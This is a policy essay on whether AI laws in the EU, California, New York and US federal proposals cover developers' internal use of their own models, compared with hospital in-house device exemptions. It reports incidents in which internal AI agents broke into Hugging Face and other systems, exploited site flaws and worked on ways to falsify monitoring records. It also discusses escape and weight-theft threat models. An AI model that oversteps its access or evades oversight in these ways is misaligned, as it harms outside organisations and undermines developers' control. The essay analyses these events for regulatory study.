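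Internal stress-testing is also normal in other industries. Transformer compares it to a carmaker letting staff drive overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the recent incidents were more like a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. His comparison fits the Hugging Face incident better, but it supports containing tests properly rather than stopping them.

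The known damage so far is limited. It consists of stolen credentials, copied data and code, and the cost of cleaning up. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also withdrew a model its own staff valued, though no law required it to, which is some evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety. Of the three Claude models, only the newest stopped, though Anthropic rightly cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

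An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. In August, OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The limited damage from the attack is less reassuring than it looks because it depended partly on which systems the agents happened to reach and how quickly other organisations responded.

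The larger scenarios remain forecasts. No developer has reported that an internal model escaped with its own weights or deliberately corrupted its successor, and no company has used one to gain a decisive lead over its rivals. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none of this has happened. But outside intrusions have already happened at two leading developers, and in both cases an internal-only model was among those responsible.

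## Which AI laws already cover a developer's own use of its models?

A rule that applies only when a model is released would have missed the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. Some newer AI laws reach further. To see how far, suppose a large company in California has a similar model, trained with more computing power than any model the company sells. Staff in California, New York and Paris use it to write code and run experiments, and no customer will ever have access to it. The questions for each law are whether it covers this model, when the duties begin, what the authority receives, and whether anyone can check what the company says.

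### A system and the model inside it

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A system is the working software, such as a coding assistant with its tools and permissions. A model is the trained component inside it, and is "general-purpose" if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there. For GPAI models, it mentions only placing on the market.

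It is easier to show that the EU AI Act covers the system. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use in the Union", which seems to describe a company that gives its Paris engineers a coding assistant. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) starts from this definition to argue in detail that the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*. He adds that Article 2(1) separately covers organisations in the Union that use an AI system, and foreign companies whose system produces output used in the Union. The Act could therefore apply even if the assistant ran only in California, once the Paris office used its research results.

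Covering the system achieves little by itself, though, because writing code for AI research is not one of the high-risk uses that carry the Act's heaviest duties on systems. The duties that fit this model's dangers apply to providers of GPAI models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Whether these duties apply here therefore depends on whether a company can place a model on the market while using it only internally.

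### Recital 97

The best arguments on both sides come from Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

According to the recital, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". Pistillo relies heavily on it. He argues that a model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to be much use for research, and that adding these turns it into a system. On his argument, the company puts the system into service when staff start using it, so the model counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and think the Act would therefore cover most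 GPAI models that companies use for internal work.

But the recital also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This may mean that the exception never covers such models, or only that they get no special relief once the company has placed them on the market in some other way.

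The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on GPAI models follow the exception closely. Pistillo cites them as listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Bird & Bird's fuller summary shows that the example covers only internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines therefore support Pistillo's argument for those processes but weaken it for other internal uses.

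Much then depends on what "essential" means. If the Californian company's model writes most of the code that keeps its paid service running, the company would struggle to call the model inessential. If the model helps to train the next product, the company could argue that its researchers would have built that product without it, only more slowly. A prototype that staff use only in tests is probably not essential to anything the company sells, but it could become essential within a few months as staff came to depend on it.

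The condition about people's rights could also bring an internal model into scope, for example if it screens job applicants or reads customers' private messages. A model that breaks into someone else's database and copies personal data affects people's rights too, though its developer would say this was not one of its internal processes.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the MDR's article on in-house devices, so lawyers have to work from a definition and a recital.

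### When does research stop being research?

Even if internal use can count as placing on the market, a company may be able to rely on a research exemption. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An AI company could argue that a model its researchers use for research is exempt.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower. A model that also helps with legal work or customer support has more than one purpose. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from *product-oriented* research, which gets no permanent exemption, and says that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. In Kwon and Casper's example, a model built to show some dangerous behaviour for safety researchers to study would be exempt, but one that speeds up commercial product development would not.

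The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research connected with developing a product is a separate category and can include full-scale production. By analogy, a small experiment in an isolated environment would be scientific, and using thousands of AI agents to improve the next model would be product-oriented.

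This comparison is sensible but far from conclusive, since no number of computing operations obviously corresponds to a tonne. Pistillo also notes that other writers have looked to EU data protection law instead. Under a recital in that law, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court applied that interpretation to the AI Act, the exemption could cover much of what AI companies do internally.

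Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act's definition of a GPAI model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". This period has an obvious end for a product on its way to customers, but the meaning of "before" is less clear for a model that the company never intends to sell.

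Pistillo argues that the period ends when internal use begins. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, reads the Act more narrowly. According to PYMNTS's summary of his article, he argues that internal research models and testing before market release are generally outside the Act, so its rules may not cover incidents in controlled testing. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) takes a view closer to Pistillo's and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

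These positions conflict less if one distinguishes using a model for work from testing it. Pistillo has the better argument about a model that a whole company depends on for its commercial work, because it is hard to describe such a model as still in a research phase. Huijts's view fits a prototype that a few researchers use in evaluations. The Californian company's model is closer to the first kind, and OpenAI's prototype was probably closer to the second. No court has decided either case.

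### What the EU's authority would see

If the Act does cover the internal model, the developer's duties begin before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and that the duties continue through later development and use. This timing doesn't determine whether a model is covered, however. A company could train two models identically and might have duties only for the one it planned to sell.

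Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could treat its offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

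The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives two main kinds of document under the code. A company's safety and security framework describes its procedures in general terms. A model report gives evaluation results and describes what a particular model can do, including how the company uses it to develop other models. Kwon and Casper say that a company must submit the detailed model report only when it places the model on the market, so for an internal-only model the AI Office would mainly see the framework and any incident reports.

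This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97. If putting an internal system into service counts as placing its model on the market, a model report should be due as well. A company that did not want to send one would have a good reason to dispute the recital, and the AI Office might not know that the model existed.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. It can now demand documents and information, and request access to the most advanced models to examine their safety. The Office could use these powers to learn a great deal about an internal model if it knew enough to ask and the company accepted that the Act applied.

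### The July incidents in Brussels

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere gave the Commission a real case. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, that OpenAI had sent a notification. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The duties on GPAI providers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

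By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relies on Euronews, says the Commission found the information they had volunteered insufficient and asked for more about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models' use. The Commission had not found a breach of the AI Act.

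It isn't clear that the Commission could find one. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt whether the Act applies to tests before a model reaches the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest its reach. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market. Article 2(8) gives some support to this view because it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had meant to run the test in isolation, but the conditions became real-world ones once its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

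The official's approach would let the Commission intervene after an escape but would do little to prevent one. On this reading, the Act could have applied to the prototype only after containment had failed, and not while OpenAI was deciding how securely to contain it. A duty to assess and reduce risks is most useful before containment fails.

The case for a duty to report the incident is stronger. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. One difference between cases is whether a released model takes part. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped carry out the attack, so it had a covered model to report on whether or not the prototype was covered. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the Commission.

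Two other incidents suggest that reporting also depends on how a company judges severity. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. In the other incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. The company was in contact with the AI Office about it, though. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but isn't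 entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

### California names internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is much clearer on the first question. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Californian company in the example would qualify. The law also mentions internal use several times.

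One part of SB 53 still applies only when a developer releases a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only internally would never need such a report.

Other duties apply whether or not the company releases a model. The company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, which must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) adds that the framework must address how the company secures the weights of unreleased models. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company.

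SB 53 does not define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper regard as the main weakness in the law's scope. The word might refer to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Since staff may grow dependent on a model gradually, the company can decide when extensive use began, and it has an obvious reason to choose a late date.

The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish information about these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Confidentiality is partly justified, because a detailed account of an internal model's weaknesses could help someone steal or misuse it.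 But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from pointing out mistakes in the company's reasoning.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must say whether internal use was involved. The Hugging Face attack might not meet the definition, which covers four kinds of incident. Two of them, tampering with or theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

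The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. This category could apply because METR found that OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify records, and the evaluation was designed to test hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could respond that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. A developer could therefore plausibly conclude that it owed California no report even though its internal model had broken into another company.

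Staff may tell the authorities what the summaries leave out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. The protection does not cover every engineer who might notice a problem, and legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed. This narrow coverage matters because the person who reports a problem may be junior, as was one of the people who warned regulators about Theranos's laboratory.

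### Can California verify what it receives?

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise. Public authorities are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The report argues that this approach produces evidence for later laws without fixing detailed rules too early.

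Kwon and Casper are more sceptical about verification. The state receives summaries but not the underlying test results or logs of what a model did. The authorities can pass reports to other parts of government, but the law creates no independent technical check of a summary's accuracy. California's attorney general can seek penalties for false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To bring a case, the state would first need some sign that a summary was wrong, which would probably have to come from an employee or an accident.

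Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They also say that important choices remain, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Parts of "trust but verify" were therefore still not in place a year after California passed the law. The report's support for the approach is unsurprising, since it grew out of an earlier California policy report, and people who worked on it have since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

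### New York and Illinois

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. Kwon and Casper, who analysed it as of January 2026, found nearly identical provisions on internal use, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively".

New York's main addition is a register of large developers. A large developer must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. California has no register and has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. New York's register identifies developers but not their internal models, so the office would know about the Californian company but not necessarily about the prototype.

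New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections like California's, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The company's New York staff would probably bring the model within the law's scope. A company without staff or operations in the state might not be covered at all.

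SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which address the weakness that Kwon and Casper found in the other two state laws. An auditor who reads only the company's framework can confirm that it has a procedure for internal models, but one with access to the logs could find out whether staff followed it.

### A federal gap and a threat to state law

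The United States has no binding federal law on internal deployment. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban only non-compliant release, but it would also require developers of advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. That duty could apply before release.

That could give a federal agency far more information than California receives. Kwon and Casper think the duty would arguably cover a company that uses a very large model to automate its own research, but they see little prospect of enforcement. The department would have to know whom to ask, and the ban on release wouldn't deter a company that doesn't plan to release anything. Unless an employee reported it, the company could ignore the duty for years.

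Another federal proposal could weaken the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Free to Build*, a commentary from that month, the draft would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how people deploy AI systems within their borders. The draft would also impose some federal requirements on large developers and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, $100 million a year to oversee evaluations.

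The draft's distinction between development and deployment is hardest to apply to internal use. When the Californian company's model writes code for its successor, the company is using one model and developing another. If a court called this development, the draft could block SB 53's rules on internal use for three years, whereas the rules might stay in force if the court called it deployment. Supporters of a single federal standard can reasonably say that developers shouldn't have to satisfy several slightly different state laws, but the draft could remove the clearest American rules on internal models before Congress passed equivalent ones. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

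The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, which would not apply to a model that the company never releases. In September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor appointed under the accord could in principle examine internal models, but a company that refused would not be breaking any law.

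### Changes between reports

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws and bills they studied: unclear scope, assessments tied to particular moments, and information that only the company holds. The disputes over "own use" and "extensively" are examples of unclear scope. But a law that clearly covered internal models could still have the other two gaps.

Suppose the Californian company assesses its model in January. During February, engineers train it further on the company's own code, give it new tools and connect it to other agents. None of these changes seems important enough to disclose, but by March the model can do things that nobody assessed in January. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the developer decides which changes are substantial enough for a new disclosure. A quarterly summary will follow, but the model may have changed again by the time an official reads it.

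The EU's code links new assessments to changes in the model, such as access to more tools or computing power. This should work better than setting a fixed date. But a company has to update its report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. The company judges this for itself, and it may never decide that a series of small changes meets that standard.

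If a stricter rule required a new assessment for every update to an internal model, developers would spend much of their time on paperwork, and the authorities would receive far more reports than they could read. Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, but the authorities have little information to judge whether a company is using it sensibly.

Incident reports narrow this information gap only after something has gone wrong, and they do not cover the weeks of ordinary use beforehand.

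For the Californian company's model, the answers under the main laws and the federal bill are as follows:

| | Does it cover the model? | When do duties begin? | What does the authority receive? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed; the case is stronger for working use than for testing | At the large pre-training run, if the Act covers the model | A general framework and reports of serious incidents; possibly a model report | The AI Office can demand documents and access, but must know what to ask for |
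| California SB 53 | Yes | Framework and quarterly summaries apply without release; review comes before "extensive" internal use | Confidential summaries and incident reports | No independent technical check; some employees have whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, if the company develops, deploys or operates it partly in New York | Registration comes before development or operation; other duties resemble California's | Registration, confidential summaries and incident reports | No independent technical check and no equivalent whistleblower protection |
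| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Arguably, but the ban applies only to release | When the department asks for material | Code, training data and weights on request | Yes in principle, if the department knows that the model exists |

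## Do the reasons for exempting hospitals apply to AI developers?

Some AI laws already cover internal models, but legislators could still treat developers as leniently as device law treats hospitals. Developers could fairly ask for this, since they also build tools for their own use. But regulators were lenient with hospitals and laboratories because they had reasons beyond the absence of sales to think that patients would be fairly safe without premarket review. Developers have a good claim to similar treatment only if those reasons also apply to them.

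The FDA gave several of these reasons for leaving laboratories' own tests alone after 1976, and the EU built small scale and unmet need into Article 5(5). Laboratories have put more weight on professional work. ARUP Laboratories, a large testing laboratory owned by the University of Utah, objected to the FDA's proposed rule partly on the ground that clinical laboratories do not act as manufacturers. An AI developer could make a matching claim for each reason:

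| Reason for the medical exemption | How it should protect patients | What an AI developer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small scale | A bad tool reaches few people | Only some of our staff use the model |
| Unmet need | Patients would otherwise have a worse tool or none | Nothing on the market is as capable |
| Makers who know their patients | Staff can discuss an odd result with the treating doctor | Our users know the model and its faults |
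| Licensed professionals | Somebody answers for each decision | Our engineers review the model's work |
| Other oversight | Another body can find the errors | Evaluators and new laws already cover us |
| Harm stays within the institution | The institution sees the harm and must deal with it | No customer has access to the model |

### Small scale and thousands of agents

Few OpenAI staff used the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. The number of human users is a poor measure of a model's reach when one person can start thousands of agents.

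No regulator has applied MDCG's criteria for "industrial scale" (volume, commercial aspects and manufacturing process) to AI agents, so they can only be applied by analogy. On volume, a developer could argue that it made one model, just as a laboratory can run one test on many samples, but an agent takes actions as well as producing results. The commercial criterion counts against a company whose model writes code for products the company sells, and so does a manufacturing process that fills large data centres. MDCG also distinguishes industrial scale from mass production, which means a continuous run of standardised items, so running identical agents wouldn't be enough to establish industrial scale.

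The small scale of in-house medical AI protected patients in a way that has no equivalent at AI developers. If a hundred hospitals each build a sepsis model, their mistakes will mostly differ, whereas a hundred agents running the same model will tend to make the same mistake. The agents at OpenAI also passed messages to one another.

According to MDCG, European regulators can ask a hospital how many units of a device it made in a given period and why it needed that many. The same question would work well for AI agents.

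### Whose need is unmet?

Laboratories make some tests that companies don't, because too few patients need them, and laboratories warned that premarket review would end many of these tests. In a survey described in *The US FDA's proposed rule on laboratory-developed tests*, 61% of respondents expected to drop tests if the rule took effect, and only 11% expected to apply for approval of all their existing ones. Most respondents opposed the rule, and the FDA later softened it, so these predictions probably overstate the loss, but the argument that review would end tests few patients need is still sound.

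The FDA accepted it in part. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Issues Final Rule to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests as Medical Devices* explains that a health system's own test could count as meeting an unmet need if no FDA-authorised test existed for the condition, or if one existed but patients couldn't get it or it wasn't meant for patients like them.

A frontier developer would easily pass a condition like this, because nothing on the market matches its newest model. Its closest rivals would pass too, so the condition would exclude few of the developers it was meant to restrain. In medicine, the need is the patient's, and the patient also takes the risk and gets the benefit. A developer's need for faster research is mostly its own, and MDCG does not accept devices that a hospital makes purely for economic reasons. Some internal work does meet other people's needs, such as finding security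 flaws in widely used software before criminals do. That would justify treating such work more lightly, but not the developer's other uses of the same model.

### Who is exposed?

The FDA also justified its policy on unmet needs by reasoning that laboratory staff and physicians within one health system discuss when a test is appropriate, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Expands Oversight to Laboratory Tests in Hospitals*. Greenberg Traurig notes that the policy did not cover an affiliated hospital under different ownership, even though its doctors might know the laboratory well. Shared ownership is a crude measure of communication, but an inspector can check it easily.

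Communication may be even better inside an AI company than inside a hospital. An engineer who gets a strange result can ask the person who trained the model. But this mainly protects the engineer and the company, and the people most at risk may be outside the company. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation and couldn't report a fault to OpenAI because it didn't know whose agents had broken in. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered had not noticed anything.

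Kwon and Casper point out that companies may use internal models to moderate content, analyse users' private behaviour or tune the algorithms that keep users engaged. These users have an account and a contract with the company, but nobody there knows their individual circumstances or owes them the care that a doctor owes a patient.

### Licences, lawsuits and accreditation

A doctor needs a licence, which a medical board can take away. An injured patient can sue for malpractice, and the court will judge the doctor against the profession's standard. Nobody needs a licence to train or run an AI model, and there is no settled professional standard for supervising AI agents. A company that carelessly harms outsiders may still have to pay damages under ordinary negligence law. But the victim would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's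 own logs.

The medical safeguards have limits too. Licensing covers the doctor who treats a sepsis patient, but usually not the data scientist who built the sepsis model. A doctor who can't see how the model reached its score can take responsibility for the treatment but hardly for the model. Even so, a physician at Duke confirmed each case before the patient went onto the treatment list, while an AI agent may take thousands of steps between human decisions.

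The closest counterpart to laboratory certification is a proposal to regulate AI developers as organisations. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the rules could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. Regulators would look at the company's procedures, including how it protects technical secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

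This resembles CLIA, which certifies a laboratory rather than each test, and it could have the same weakness. A well-run AI company can have a dangerous model, just as a well-run laboratory can sell a test that predicts nothing. The Carnegie Endowment paper allows for this by letting some requirements apply to the model itself.

### Oversight by somebody else

When the FDA tried to end its general exemption in 2024, it kept exemptions for some tests that other bodies already oversaw, including tests that match transplant donors with recipients. Laboratories often have to change these tests quickly when an organ becomes available. The FDA was willing to leave them exempt because national transplant programmes set rules for the tests and investigate conflicting results. The programmes also require laboratories to meet accreditation standards, though the agency said that accreditation alone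 would not have been enough.

The FDA exempted military and veterans' laboratories because their departments had experts to evaluate the tests and were taking steps to track them all and report problems centrally. Two commenters objected that the veterans' programme did not match FDA regulation. For forensic tests, the FDA relied on the courts, where a defendant's lawyer can challenge the result.

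In each case, the agency could name someone else who might catch a wrong result. For internal AI models, the people who might do this are in a weaker position. Outside evaluators such as METR have mostly depended on access that the company chose to grant, and California receives summaries it can't readily verify. A developer that accepted permanent outside oversight, including access to its logs, would have a much better claim to lighter rules.

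### Can the harm be contained or undone?

The FDA's exemption never covered blood donor screening or tests for declared emergencies. The agency excluded the emergency tests partly because false results can mislead public health decisions as well as harm the patient. Medical regulators were therefore already stricter when a mistake could affect people other than the person tested. By the same reasoning, an agent that might reach the internet is a poor candidate for an exemption, while a model that summarises meeting notes on an isolated computer could be a good one.

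Hospital tools aren't fully isolated either. The FDA warned that many laboratory tests connect to other computer systems, so an attacker might use them to reach genetic data. In two cases, it told laboratories about security flaws in research versions of instruments, which the laboratories might not otherwise have known about. But these warnings didn't cover the risk that a tool might itself attack outsiders, as an AI agent can.

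If a sepsis model fails, the hospital can switch it off and rely on its nurses and doctors again. Switching it off can't undo a death, but it prevents the model from harming anyone else. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why this may not work for a powerful AI model. Stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but the trained weights remain dangerous as long as somebody could steal them. In a discussion of *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, its author adds that an internal test might "irreparably breach containment". Both kinds of model can cause permanent harm, but a hospital can be more confident that switching its model off will prevent further harm.

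### Where the developer has the better case

Technical expertise is a stronger reason for exempting AI developers than for exempting hospitals. Belgian inspectors found that some hospitals had little expertise in deciding whether their software was a medical device, whereas a leading AI company's staff probably understand their model better than any regulator does. But knowing a model well doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run with unusual activity could continue.

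Engineers at an AI developer also know that their assistant is experimental and can refuse to rely on it, whereas patients may not know that a sepsis model is scoring them.

Developers can also argue that researchers need freedom to test models. Nobody can write a complete safety file for a model before measuring its abilities, and measuring them means running it. Device law makes a similar allowance. According to MDCG, products sold for research fall outside the device regulations as long as people use them only for research, but Article 5(5) applies once a hospital gives them a medical purpose. A similar rule for AI would leave experiments fairly free and cover a model once the company relied on it for other work. But it would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which did its damage during a test.

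The best argument for leniency may be that internal use can serve as a trial before release. A hospital's in-house tool goes from the hospital's own trials to patients without any outside assessment. AI developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so expert users encounter its faults before the public does. OpenAI's staff found and corrected problems in its long-running model this way. If the law made internal use as difficult as release, a company might release a model sooner, with less experience of how it behaves. Even METR, which wants more attention to earlier stages, thinks that testing before release is probably necessary.

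This argument doesn't apply to a model that the company never intends to release. Like the hospital's tool, such a model won't be assessed later, but it puts more strangers at risk.

### Where the two are most alike

Hospitals and laboratories can keep their own tests in-house and send out the results, and some American laboratories built national businesses this way. An AI developer can likewise keep its model private and sell code the model wrote, or a successor the model helped to train. The developer's outputs may carry more risk, because a successor can inherit a fault and repeat it for every user, while a blood result affects one patient's treatment.

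Hospitals and AI developers also judge their own products. A hospital decides whether a commercial device is good enough to replace its own, and a developer decides whether a model is safe enough for more staff to use. Each knows its tool well and benefits from a favourable answer. Theranos showed the harm a dishonest maker can do, but an honest team can also be too confident in something it has spent years building.

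In-house medical AI also keeps changing, and MDCG leaves hospitals to decide which changes are critical enough to evaluate. An AI company has to make this decision far more often, because connecting an unchanged model to a new tool can make it more dangerous.

### Has anyone made this comparison before?

One search of research preprints and one of the wider web found no comparison of in-house devices or laboratory-developed tests with internal AI deployment, but these searches could easily have missed an article in a law or health policy journal. Several writers have proposed an FDA for AI, but their proposals borrow the agency's approval process rather than its exemptions.

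The literature on internal deployment is small and recent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites the report by Stix and colleagues, a paper by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, an essay by Steven Adler, and the International AI Safety Report, all from 2025 or 2026.

METR, which comes closest to making this comparison, groups medical devices with cars and children's toys as products whose main risk is to the consumer, so testing them before sale is a sensible safeguard. It argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing a model or using it internally can endanger the public. It compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone deploys them. This is a good objection to copying ordinary device approval, but it doesn't address in-house devices, which expose patients to risk without being sold.

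### Permission before possession

Stix and colleagues reviewed medical devices along with new drugs, research reactors, experimental aircraft, dangerous pathogens and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. They gave most attention to industries where an accident could cause great harm that spreads fast and widely and is hard to put right. Within these industries, they looked for cases where a government agency oversees the use of products before their release.

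Stix and colleagues considered only fields with existing oversight, which excluded any field where the law leaves in-house use mostly alone, as it does with American laboratory tests. Their examples show that governments can regulate a product before its release, but not what happens when governments don't. They also describe what the rules require without measuring how well the rules work.

The American rules on pathogens are the strictest of the three sets. According to Stix and colleagues, nobody may possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus, without a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services. All applicants, whether or not they intend to sell anything, must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

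A manufacturer must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical for commercial purposes. Quantities made solely for research are exempt if they are no larger than the research reasonably needs. The manufacturer needs no permission to make them, but it must assess the health risks from the information it has and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its employees.

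A manufacturer that wants to try out a new chemical on a limited market must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum quantity, how many people will receive or be exposed to the chemical, and how long the trial will last.

A company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide before selling it needs an experimental use permit. To get one, it gives the EPA the results of earlier tests, including any evidence of harm to the environment or to plants and animals other than the target pest. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are insufficient.

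These rules only partly suit AI models. The pathogen rules address theft, which is also one of METR's main worries about powerful models. But officials can list dangerous organisms in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. Regulators would have to grant a permit to possess a model before it was trained, based on a forecast of its abilities or a rough measure such as computing power.

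The exception for chemical research closely resembles the hospital exemption, since the manufacturer assesses the risk itself and no agency has to agree first. The manufacturer must also warn people of the risk, which works in a laboratory because it knows who will handle the substance. An AI developer can warn its staff, but it can't warn the outside companies its agents might attack, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

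Pesticide permits may be a better guide for AI agents. Applicants submit results from earlier tests, so some testing must be possible before they have a permit, and the permit then covers a riskier stage. A developer could similarly test a model in isolation and need permission only before connecting it to outside systems. Somebody would also have to check the isolation, because in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their tests were isolated.

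## What rules for internal use have been proposed, and how would the medical conditions translate?

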